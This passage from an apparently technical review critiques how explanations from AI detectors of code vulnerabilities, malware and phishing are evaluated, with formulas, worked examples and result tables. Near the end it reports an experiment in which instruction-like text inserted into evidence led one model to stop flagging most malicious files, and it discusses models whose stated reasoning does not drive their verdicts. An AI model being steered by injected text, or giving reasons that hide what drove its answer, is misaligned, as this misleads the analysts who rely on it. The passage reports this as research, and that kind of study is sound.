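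Sometimes a vulnerability can't be traced to a faulty line. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a Python method for publishing drafts that checked whether the user may publish, but not whether the user may publish that draft. The method looks safe on its own, but there is evidence against it elsewhere: similar methods pass the draft to the permission check, and the default policy allows any user to publish.

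### Detection Alignment

In *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) propose Detection Alignment, an agreement score for lines of code. An explainer gives each token an attribution, which they call its relevance. They define a line's relevance as the sum over its tokens, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The sum includes punctuation, such as the brackets and semicolons that explainers highlighted in VulDeePecker, and it can favor long lines.

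The score treats the explanation as a fuzzy set, in which a line can be a partial member. A line with relevance 0.6 belongs to the set to degree 0.6. In the reference, a line's membership is 1 if it is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. The overlap is a Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. With $r_l$ as the relevance of line $l$ and $g_l$ as its membership in the reference,

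$$DA = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

Here is an invented function that copies a name of any length into a buffer of 50 characters.

| Line | Relevance | Reference | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `void save(char *name) {` | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| `char buf[50];` | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| `strcpy(buf, name);` | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| `write_log(buf);` | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
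| `}` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Detection Alignment is 0.6/2.7, or 0.22. If the copying line and the logging line swapped relevance, the right line would rank first, but the score would only be 1/2.3, or 0.43. Any other line with some relevance adds to the denominator, so long functions tend to get low scores.

Pintore and colleagues trained three detectors, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, on each of three datasets. They tested them all on 18,864 BigVul functions, about a thousand of which were vulnerable. They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP (a version of LRP for transformers), and the attention weights in the first and last layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Vulnerable functions that a detector missed counted as zero.

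| Training data | Detector | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
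| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

LineVul trained on PrimeVul is omitted because it hardly worked. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most of the correct verdicts depend on lines unrelated to the vulnerability.

### Detector, explainer or reference?

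The scores are very low, partly because of the formula. In one function, the vulnerable `strcpy` line had a relevance of 0.3538, and the score was 0.3538/8.3921, or 0.04. If that line had had the top relevance of 1 and the others had stayed the same, the score would have been 1/8.3921, or 0.12, which is about the average for the detectors trained on BigVul. A score near 0.12 therefore doesn't show that an explainer ranked the vulnerable line low. Pintore and colleagues give no chance level, but in a 20-line function with one vulnerable line, a relevance of 0.5 for every line would give a score of 0.05.

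The score also doesn't account for false alarms. CodeT5 trained on Devign has the best alignment in the table, but its F1 is 0.10, which a detector would get by flagging every function. The PrimeVul row for CodeBERT may contain a calculation error. An F1 of 0.17 means the detector found at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, so its average alignment on those would be about 0.001 at most, far below the level of evenly spread relevance.

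The score also depends on the explainer. For the same detector, CodeT5 trained on BigVul, it is 0.122 with first-layer attention and 0.078 with Integrated Gradients. Pintore and colleagues acknowledge that attention is often unreliable and that faithfulness tests could help distinguish a misaligned detector from a poor explainer, but they did not run such tests on these detectors.

Truncated input and the choice of reference lines can also lower the score. The detectors read only the first 510 tokens, and 426 of the vulnerable functions were longer than that. If the vulnerable line came after the cut, no faithful explanation could have included it. The reference consists of the lines changed by the patch, following the method of LineVul's developers. A detector that relied on an exploitable line the patch left unchanged would therefore get a low score.

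Even so, Pintore and colleagues may well be right about the detectors. In the `strcpy` function, a CodeBERT model trained on Devign gave high relevance to a nearby call to `memcpy`, another copying function. Among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, `memcpy` occurs in 766 and `strcpy` in 36, so the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities. Replacing the call with equivalent code would test this. Running the detector on the patched function is another test, and it needs no explainer. Risse and colleagues cite earlier work in which state-of-the-art detectors were barely better than random guessing at distinguishing vulnerable functions from patched ones.

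### DREA and lucky hits

Detectors built on language models can explain their verdicts in words, which makes some mistakes easier to see. In an example from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable, but its explanation identified a call to `sprintf` as the flaw and described the use of `strncpy`, the actual flaw, favorably. A developer who followed this explanation would repair the wrong line. Across ten models, Lu and colleagues found that 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) came with a wrong reason.

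Sun and Meng measured the same problem for DREA, a system in which one language model plans the investigation and a cheaper one searches the project's files. They tested it on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions. For each vulnerable function that DREA flagged, another language model, GPT-4.1, received the CVE description, the commit message, the changed lines, the documented type of weakness and DREA's final analysis. It judged the analysis by four criteria:

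- The type of vulnerability matches the documented one.
- The analysis points to the right parts of the code.
- It identifies the root cause.
- The attack it describes is consistent with the real vulnerability.

The judge then gave one overall verdict on the reason. Sun and Meng call a correct detection with an inaccurate reason a lucky hit:

$$\text{Lucky Hit Rate} = \frac{\text{true positives with an inaccurate reason}}{\text{all true positives}}$$

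They compared DREA with the same models given only the function.

| Model | Setting | Vulnerable functions flagged (of 100) | With the right reason | Lucky Hit Rate | Patched functions flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | function only | 39 | 23 | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% | 38 |
| GLM-4.7 | function only | 54 | 29 | 46% | 43 |
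| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | function only | 42 | 31 | 26% | 25 |

With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 13 more vulnerabilities for the right reason and 28 more for the wrong one, which gave it a worse Lucky Hit Rate than it had without DREA. Sun and Meng think the additional detections are harder cases. A report should give the number of correctly explained detections as well as the rate, because a detector can lower its rate by flagging only easy cases.

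Many lucky hits may be false alarms that happened to occur on vulnerable functions. With DREA, GPT-5.2 gave the right reason for 36 vulnerable functions and flagged 17 of the other 64 (27%), close to the 28% of patched functions it flagged. The two rates are also close for GLM-4.7 (40% and 38%), but not for DeepSeek-V3.2 (69% and 45%). When the reasons were wrong, the models often cited "insufficient input validation" regardless of the actual vulnerability, an explanation that could be given for almost any function.

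### SBVUL's right-reason criterion

SBVUL looks for exploitable statements in C and C++ functions. One language-model agent proposes candidate statements, and a second agent confirms each one, rules it out, or marks it uncertain. The system labels a function vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

Pinzger and colleagues needed a reference that didn't rely on the changed lines. They gave a language model, Opus 5.5, the CVE description, the commit message and the patch, and asked it to identify the exploitable statements. Two authors then checked its answers for all 200 functions. They revised the answers for six functions and replaced four other functions that had no exploitable statement because the flaw was a missing statement. Because they saw the model's answers first, they may have accepted statements they would not have chosen themselves. Opus 5.5 was also one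 of the models tested, although it didn't receive the CVE description or the patch during the test.

A vulnerable function counts as correct for the right reason only if a confirmed statement is in the reference and a judge, Sonnet 5.5, accepts the explanation. A pair counts only if the system also labels the patched version benign. Pinzger and colleagues also report a more lenient criterion. Under this criterion, a correct explanation counts at any line, and a flagged patched function is wrong only if an explanation identifies the vulnerability that the patch fixed. All numbers below are out of 200.

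| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | For the right reason | Patched functions flagged | Correct pairs, labels only | Correct pairs, right reason | Correct pairs, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 83 | 52 | 46 | 47 | 35 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 167 | 113 | 121 | 59 | 42 | 115 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 117 | 86 | 74 | 52 | 44 | 85 |
| Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 187 | 146 | 108 | 84 | 73 | 151 |

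Between 22% and 37% of the correctly flagged functions were flagged without the right reason, a slightly smaller share than in DREA. However, the studies used different languages and models, and SBVUL's criterion is stricter because it also requires the right line.

The same output from Opus 5.5 contains 73 or 151 correct pairs, depending on the criterion. The judge accepted 94% to 99% of the explanations attached to a correct line, so checking the line alone would have given nearly the same result at no cost. But it would have missed some good explanations, because the judge accepted another 30 to 84 per configuration that named the root cause but pointed to a different line.

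### Does the explanation use the line it is given?

Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, studied three models that work in sequence. The first flags a function, the second predicts the vulnerable line, and the third, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes an explanation. To test how the third model uses its input, they had it explain 50 vulnerable functions under four conditions. Two people rated each explanation without seeing which condition it came from, though they could often guess. The first four scores run from 1 to 5, and the last column is the share of explanations with an unsupported claim.

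| Input to the explanation model | Root cause | Support from evidence | Weakness type | Usefulness for repair | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Function and predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Function, predicted line and predicted type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| Function, correct line and correct type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 0.87 |

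The model clearly uses the line. With a predicted line, the score for support from evidence rose by 1.15 points (95% interval 0.62 to 1.67). But the root-cause score did not improve, so the model seems to have cited the line without identifying what was wrong with it. Adding the predicted weakness type didn't help. Providing the correct line and type together improved two scores, and a smaller gain in the root-cause score was not significant after correction for 15 comparisons. Even with the correct line and type, 87% of the explanations contained an unsupported claim.

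The last condition changes the line and the type at once, so it doesn't show which one helped. Le and Huynh also didn't try a deliberately wrong line. An equally confident explanation based on a harmless line would have shown that the model repeats its input without checking it.

The low scores partly reflect the small model. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), explanations by Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.94 out of 2 for correctness and comprehensiveness in a manual evaluation. The two studies used different scales, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

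### What if the detector found a different vulnerability?

A function can have two flaws, and the CVE record may describe only one. Sun and Meng count a detector's reason as inaccurate if it names a plausible vulnerability other than the recorded one, and they count a false alarm if it flags a patched function for another flaw. Their scoring would therefore penalize a detector for finding a real flaw that the record omits.

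One reply is that the strict rule measures only whether the system found the documented vulnerability, which is all that evaluators can check against the reference. Nobody has verified the alternatives, and giving credit for every plausible one would reward a system for listing many suspected vulnerabilities.

This has a large effect on SBVUL's results. Opus 5.5 flagged 108 patched functions, and the scores under the lenient criterion imply that only 18 or 19 of these flags pointed to the vulnerability that the patch had fixed. The other 90 or so concerned something else, and the lenient criterion does not count any of them as errors. Some may be real flaws, but it would be surprising if nearly half of all the patched functions tested contained another exploitable one. Lu and colleagues use a similar lenient rule for patched code, but it had little effect on their hand-coded sample, where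 only 14 of 400 explanations had correct reasoning about patched code but the wrong label.

The best solution is to have experts examine a random sample of the rejected explanations, and to report how many explanations point to the documented vulnerability, to another confirmed vulnerability, or to neither. The strict and lenient scores could then serve as lower and upper limits, and the sample could be used to estimate where the true score falls between them.

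### Can a language model judge the reason?

A language-model judge may accept an explanation because it is fluent and uses the right vocabulary. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example in which an outdated comment wrongly suggests that a function frees an object. The detector and the judge both relied on the comment, so the detector gave a false reason for a correct verdict and the judge accepted it. To catch such errors, the researchers had detectors record each memory operation in a structured format that software could check against the code. A judge that read prose explanations found no error in 86.8% of the cases where these mechanical checks found one. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the prose and the structured record are separate outputs and may contain different mistakes.

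The judges in the other studies have an easier task. They receive the documented cause and only have to decide whether an explanation matches it, while the judge in Hu and colleagues' test had to find errors without a reference. Human checks suggest that they do this well:

| Study | Check of the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Meng | two security researchers, 50 cases | 96% and 94% agreement with the judge (kappa 0.92 and 0.88), kappa 0.84 between the two people |
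| Lu and colleagues | hand coding of 400 cases | judge wrong on 9% of the reasons it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted |
| Pinzger and colleagues | second language model | 96% to 98% agreement (kappa 0.93 to 0.95) |

If the error rates that Lu and colleagues found apply to all their correct verdicts, the share with a wrong reason falls only from 30.3% to about 29%. Sun and Meng's check is less precise because, with 50 cases, agreement of 96% has a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 99%. The check for SBVUL is the weakest because the same wording may lead two language models to overrate an explanation. The requirement that the explanation also point to the right line offers some protection, since wording doesn't affect whether a line number is correct.

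None of these checks tests wording directly. One could do so by changing only `strncpy` to `sprintf` in an accepted explanation, which a reliable judge should then reject.

### Stating the right reason and using it

If a detector passes all these checks by naming the right line, cause and attack, its stated reason is correct and gives a developer what they need to repair the code. Whether that reason also produced the verdict depends partly on how the system works.

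In X-LocVul, the explanation can't have produced the verdict, because the first model flags the function before the third writes the explanation. In SBVUL, a confirmed statement produces the verdict on the function through a fixed rule. As with the formula in Choi's malware system, this doesn't show how the language model came to confirm the statement. DREA's planning model gives its verdict and reason together, and the four criteria don't test whether one depends on the other.

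The patched functions provide a partial test, because repairing the documented flaw should change the verdict if that flaw was the only reason for it. Opus 5.5 flagged 146 functions for the right reason but called only 73 of their patched versions benign. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 113 for the right reason and called 42 of the patched versions benign. In the remaining pairs, the system still confirmed a supposed flaw after the repair, so it would probably have flagged the original function even if it had missed the documented flaw.

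Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 777 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. In 32.3% of the pairs, their mechanical checks found exactly the same errors in the reasoning about both versions. Errors were also about as common in the reasoning behind correct verdicts as in the reasoning behind incorrect ones. If the stated reasoning had determined the verdicts, sound reasoning should have led to correct verdicts more often, although some of the errors may have been too minor to matter.

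A model's stated reasons can depend on superficial features of the code. Lu and colleagues took 100 small test programs, removed comments and names that revealed the flaw, then renamed variables and added code that never runs. The vulnerabilities stayed the same, but the models' F1 score for correct reasoning fell by an average of 26.7 points, or by 14.5 points when the prompt named the type of weakness to look for. If a model stops giving a reason after a variable is renamed, it probably didn't reach that reason by following the flaw through the code, even if the reason was correct. To show that a stated reason produced a verdict, researchers need to alter the reasoning or the evidence behind it and check whether the verdict changes.

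## Judging explanations that language models write

Researchers can check an explanation of vulnerable code against the patch. Phishing and malware have no patch, so researchers usually ask an expert or another language model whether the explanation is right. Such approval is weaker evidence of faithfulness for a written explanation than for an attribution list.

An attribution list can only rank the features a classifier received, while a language model can also draw on what it learned about security in training. Suppose a language model flags invoice_viewer.exe only because it recognizes the file name from a malware report. The file also shows that the program can inject code into other processes and starts at login. Analysts commonly treat these behaviors as suspicious, so the model could still cite both as its reasons.

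Cohen (2025), in *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis*, describes a case where security knowledge had no effect on the verdict. A language model that checks web pages wrote that a personal blog used an old version of the JavaScript library jQuery with known vulnerabilities, but still classified the blog as benign. Its explanations included minor weaknesses of this kind for 20 of 100 harmless pages. If such a remark accompanied a "malicious" verdict, a reader could easily mistake it for one of the reasons.

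If a fluent model's unfaithful explanations agree with experts 90% of the time, then in the earlier calculation, which uses invented numbers, agreement with experts lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful from 0.70 to 0.60.

### Changing the input or the reasoning

Choi summarizes two 2023 studies that tested whether models' stated reasoning is faithful. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, showed that explanations can omit factors that influence the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning that models write before they answer and found that how much the models relied on it varied across tasks and models.

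Both tests would work for a phishing detector. To look for an omitted factor, a researcher could add a note to a harmless email saying that a mail filter has already flagged it. If the verdict changes to "phishing" and the explanation mentions only the sender and the urgent tone, it has left out what changed the verdict. To test the reasoning, the researcher could edit the model's written steps, changing "the link leads to an unrelated site" to "the link leads to the bank's own site", and let the model continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, the model may not have used that sentence, or it may have had enough other evidence.

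Newer work studies reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) studies how faithful this text is, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the thinking and the final answer diverge in open-weight models. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) is about "epiphenomenal" reasoning, which is text that accompanies an answer without influencing it. Even with a long chain of thought to read, an analyst still needs an intervention to show that the verdict depended on it.

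### CC-SHAP and phishing emails

CC-SHAP, a measure that Parcalabescu and Frank introduced, compares the parts of the input that drive the verdict with the parts that drive the explanation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* applied it to emails:

1. Hide random sets of tokens (words or parts of words) in the email and measure how each token changes the probability of the verdict. This gives each token $j$ a SHAP attribution $p_j$.
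2. Estimate in the same way how much each token of the email contributes to the explanation. This gives a second attribution, $e_j$.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists.

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j p_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

CC-SHAP is 1 if the words' attributions for the verdict are proportional to their attributions for the explanation. Suppose "urgent", "Chase" and "survey" have attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the verdict. If their attributions for the explanation are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is 0.31.

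The study tested three models on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Accuracy, phishing | Accuracy, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

Three models are too few to establish the trade-off between accuracy and consistency that the researchers see in these results. The accuracies are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 phishing emails. The 95% interval is about 22% to 61% for Llama 2 and 58% to 92% for Wizard. The table describes the models before the researchers trained them to detect phishing. After training, both Llama models were more accurate than Wizard (91% and 93% against 84% on validation data), but the study gives no CC-SHAP scores for the trained versions.

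One phishing email posed as a survey from the bank Chase but came from an address ending in ".gov". Llama 2 classified it as legitimate and had the highest CC-SHAP of the three models, 0.991. Llama 3 (0.900) and Wizard (0.285) both classified it as phishing. Their explanations gave much the same reasons, namely that the address did not belong to Chase and that the email pressed the reader to act quickly. An analyst would probably rate the two explanations about equally. But the words that influenced Wizard most included "participate", "subscribe" and "update", which suggests that its explanation was less faithful than Llama 3's, though reading the explanations would not have revealed this.

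CC-SHAP doesn't evaluate what an explanation states, so "the address belongs to Chase" and "the address does not belong to Chase" could get the same score if the same words in the email prompted both. It also measures only the influence of the email's words. The Llama models labeled at least 80% of all the emails legitimate, so they probably had a general tendency towards that answer. An explanation that omits this tendency is incomplete, but CC-SHAP can't detect the omission.

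A score could also be high because hiding certain words disrupts whatever the model writes. The study has no control for this. Researchers could test for it by having the model summarize the email and comparing the words that drive the summary with those that drive the verdict. If that similarity were also 0.97, we could learn little about the Llama models' explanations from their scores.

### An expert's ratings of web-page explanations

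CC-SHAP measures a link between verdict and explanation but doesn't check whether the explanation is right. Cohen's study checks that, but doesn't measure the link. Its system runs a small language model inside the browser and gives it suspicious patterns from a page's code, the page's behavior in a sandbox and its visible text. On 100 malicious and 100 harmless pages, the most accurate of four such models classified 92% correctly, compared with 85% for a random forest.

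A security expert rated a sample of the explanations for correctness, detail and clarity. The expert judged 90% "correct and sufficient", 8% partly correct or vague, and 2% incorrect or partly invented. For example, the model wrote in one explanation that a page asked for credit card details when it did not. Cohen gives no sample size with these figures, so we can't tell how precise they are. A second expert might also have been stricter.

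The ratings measure plausibility and, because the expert also looked for invented details, some groundedness. They don't measure faithfulness. In the phishing response format that Cohen prints, the model gives its verdict before it lists the indicators. Language models generate text in order, so the listed indicators can't have influenced the verdict. They may still describe what the model picked up from the page, but the expert had no way to check this.

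The prompt also lists things to look for, such as login forms with unusual field names, so a model can give expert-sounding reasons by repeating its instructions. A better test would remove the evidence that the explanation cites and run the model again. For example, if an explanation cites a mismatch between the brand and the web address, a researcher could replace the address with the brand's real one.

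### AsmRAG: true statements about one function

In AsmRAG, Karbab's malware detector, the explanation also comes after the verdict. It covers a single function, chosen because it closely resembles many functions of one malware family. The 2,148 claims in these explanations varied in reliability.

| Type of claim | Number | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as constants and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
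| Structural, such as how the code uses system functions | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioral, such as the code's role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

Half of the claims are mechanical, which raises the overall figure because these claims are the easiest to get right. They also reveal the least about whether a program is malicious. Of the behavioral claims, which probably matter most to an analyst, 18% lacked full support.

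The labels come from a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which judged every claim three times. To check them, a reverse engineer with 11 years of experience independently labeled 200 claims and disagreed with the model on 19. Only three of the disagreements were between "supported" and "unsupported".

Karbab reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for this comparison, which doesn't fit the other numbers. If the 200 claims had the same mix of labels as the full set, chance agreement would be about 83%, and 19 disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.43. The judge agreed with the engineer on 90.5% of the claims, but a judge that labeled every claim "supported" would probably have agreed about as often.

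A second check is more convincing because it doesn't need a judge. For 120 explanations of programs with available source code, Karbab used a script to search the source for the algorithms and constants that each explanation named. Only 11 of 527 references (2.1%) were missing.

Like the judge, the script checks groundedness, although Karbab calls this "faithfulness". AsmRAG flags a program if more than 15% of its functions, excluding library code, resemble malicious ones. Suppose 40 of a program's 200 functions do, and the explanation describes one of them perfectly. Deleting that function lowers the share from 20% to 19.6%, so the detector would still flag the program. A faithful explanation would have to mention the other 39. In Karbab's own example, from the Ramnit malware family, the detector flagged 98% of the functions, and the explanation describes one that looks up system functions.

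Karbab's comparison with SHAP has a similar problem. One score measures how much an explanation's details stay the same when a compiler optimizes the program, which changes its machine code but not its behavior. AsmRAG scores 0.84, while SHAP explanations of a classifier based on EMBER features score 0.29. But that classifier's F1 fell from 93% on unoptimized programs to 76% on heavily optimized ones, so optimization affects its verdicts. A faithful explanation of this classifier should therefore change too, but the score penalizes SHAP for such changes.

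### Scoring reports against analysts' reports

*Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' analyses of Android malware with reports by professional analysts. Their benchmark, MalEval, contains 230 malicious apps, 25 harmless ones and 62 reports from security companies. Many apps share a report because analysts often describe a whole malware family in a single report.

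GPT-5 converted each report into a list of behaviors, such as privacy stealing, and a list of evidence. Each piece of evidence has an action, an asset and a target, for example "steal, text messages, attacker's server". Four researchers checked the result and corrected 28 errors. The tested model has to produce the same format from the app's code. MalEval then compares each piece of its evidence with the analysts':

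$$S = 0.6\,s_{\text{action}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{asset}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{target}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the evidence counts as correct if $S$ is at least 0.8. Matching the action and asset gives 0.9, and no other pair reaches 0.8, so the target never affects the result. A model gets full credit for correctly reporting the theft of text messages even if it wrongly names an advertising network as the recipient.

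MalEval also tests groundedness. It checks whether the functions that a model cites exist, and language-model judges decide whether those functions support the claim.

Another test, a deletion test of the explanation, checks whether a model's statements depend on the code or only repeat what malware usually does. It removes the 10% of function summaries that the model rated most sensitive, replaces them with lower-ranked ones, and measures how far the match with the analysts' evidence falls. If the match hardly falls, the model may be writing from general knowledge, although the remaining functions may also contain the same evidence. The test does not show whether the verdict depends on the model's statements.

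*Malaika* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses these references to score a system of cooperating agents. An "Explorer" investigates a suspicious function, a "Reviewer" checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and a "Summarizer" combines the accepted findings into a report with a verdict. The table compares Malaika with MalEval's simpler pipeline and with LAMD, an earlier system that analyzes the code around sensitive functions.

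| System | Match with analysts' behaviors (F1) | Report quality, rated by language models | Malware category (F1) | Malware recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | 69.4% | 56.2% | 45.7% | 93.1% |
| MalEval pipeline | 61.5% | 43.9% | 27.0% | 90.6% |
| LAMD | 57.2% | 39.9% | 28.6% | 78.3% |

Malaika's reports agree best with the analysts. However, the comparison has no model-free baseline, such as a fixed list of the most common behaviors, which might score fairly well because there are only 12 possible behavior labels.

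The scores also do not show that Malaika's verdicts depend on the behaviors in its reports. A version without the static-analysis tools recognized 98.3% of the malware, more than the full system, but its explanations were worse. Their match with the behaviors analysts identified fell to 64.4%. On a subset of 20 apps, the share of reported ATT&CK techniques that were in the reference fell from 68% to 28%.

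The references for those 20 apps list the techniques documented for each malware family, so they can also be wrong about a particular app, and these errors can lower the agreement score of a grounded explanation. For one app from the GolfSpy family, Qian and colleagues inspected the mismatches by hand. Malaika had named 8 techniques that were in the reference and 3 that were not, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had named 8 that were and 9 that were not. Four of these 12 apparent errors were real behaviors missing from the reference, such as the spyware's disguise as a prayer app. Counting them as correct raises precision from 73% to 82% for Malaika and from 47% to 65% for Claude Code.

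### MARS: a verdict computed from claims

Choi's system, MARS, avoids part of the problem by computing the verdict from the language model's claims. Each category of claim has a fixed weight $w$, and the severities from 1 to 5 correspond to multipliers $m$ of 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. The score is the sum over all claims:

$$S = \sum_c w_{\text{category}(c)} \cdot m_{\text{severity}(c)}$$

Here is how MARS might score invoice_viewer.exe, with invented severities.

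| Claim | Weight | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is packed. | 1.2 | 3 | 1.20 |
| The program imports functions for injecting code. | 2.2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| A registry path starts it at login. | 2.0 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Total | | | 5.95 |

A file is classified as benign if its score is below a threshold, malicious if the score is at least twice the threshold, and suspicious in between. Choi set the threshold separately for each language model, at 6.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.025 for GLM-5.2 and 2.575 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the same three claims, the file would be classified as benign with Gemini, suspicious with GLM and malicious with DeepSeek, so an analyst needs the threshold as well as the claims to understand a verdict.

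With both, the analyst can see exactly how much each claim contributed. Without the registry claim, for example, the score would be 3.95. When Choi recalculated 9,456 stored verdicts from their claims, every one matched. No other system in this comparison links its stated reasons to its verdict so directly.

The link doesn't make the claims true. If Gemini also falsely claimed that the program records keystrokes, in the same category as the injection claim and with severity 5, the score would rise to 9.25 and the verdict would change from benign to suspicious. That claim would be a faithful part of the explanation because it changed the verdict.

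The language model could also decide first that a file is malicious and then choose claims and severities to match. Choi ran each of three models ten times on the same evidence. Depending on the model, all ten verdicts were identical for only 50% to 67% of the Windows files. The formula was the same each time, so the claims must have changed.

In an experiment similar to the test for omitted factors, Choi inserted text that looked like instructions into the evidence about malicious files. With Gemini, 28 of the 44 files that had triggered an alert no longer did, compared with 5 of 75 for Gemma4-31B and none of 64 for GLM. The inserted text probably influenced which claims Gemini wrote, but a list of claims about a program's behavior need not mention it.

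The same models were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points more accurate when they gave a verdict directly than when the formula computed it from their claims. But the claims would not be a faithful explanation of a direct verdict, because they play no part in it. The two methods also seem to depend on different evidence. Removing certain indicator fields lowered the share of malware that triggered an alert by 29 percentage points for verdicts computed from the claims and by 10 percentage points for direct verdicts.

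Even the justification for a direct verdict may come from a different run than the verdict itself. Choi collected justifications by querying the models again, separately from the recorded verdicts. In a later repetition on malicious files, about 8% of the direct labels changed, mostly between "suspicious" and "malicious". Evaluators should save the verdict and the justification from the same response.

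### Which property each study measured

| Study | Plausibility | Groundedness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* | no | no | partly: whether the same words drive verdict and explanation |
| Cohen | yes: ratings by one expert | partly: the expert looked for invented details | no |
| Karbab | no | yes: claims checked against machine code and source code | no |
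| Zheng and colleagues | yes: match with analysts' reports | yes: whether cited functions exist and support the claim | partly: whether the stated evidence depends on the most sensitive code |
| Qian and colleagues | yes: match with the same reports and with documented techniques | partly: mismatches checked by hand for one app | no |
| Choi | no | no | from claims to verdict: guaranteed by the formula; from evidence to claims: no |

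## Asking analysts to judge explanations

The expert who rated Cohen's web-page explanations judged finished texts and had no alert to handle. In a security operations center, analysts read an explanation to decide whether to close an alert or investigate it. Studies need different designs to measure whether analysts like an explanation, whether they trust it, whether they make better decisions with it, and whether they can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

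| What the study measures | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| Liking | Analysts see several kinds of explanation and rate or discuss them. |
| Trust | Analysts see right and wrong verdicts, and the researcher compares how far they rely on each. |
| Decisions | Analysts work on cases with known answers. Chance decides who sees only the verdict and who also sees the explanation. |
| Telling faithful from unfaithful | Analysts judge a mixture of both, after the researcher has tested each explanation against the model. |

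Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that analysts who can only read the explanations would do badly at the last task. A study of that task should therefore also let analysts alter the input and rerun the model.

### What practitioners say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022. Only two were security analysts; seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the history of the suspicious file or address. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would help, but only three to seven had encountered it, so most of this approval came from people who had never encountered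 the kind of explanation they were judging.

Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right. Some would compare the highlighted features with their own reasoning, which is an informal version of an agreement score. Nine wanted to learn about the attack itself. One manager said an explanation "would build my own mental heuristic model" of what to look out for. These two aims can conflict. A faithful explanation of the toy detector would help someone check the model, but an analyst who used it to learn about malware might conclude that linker version 2.25 is a sign of malware.

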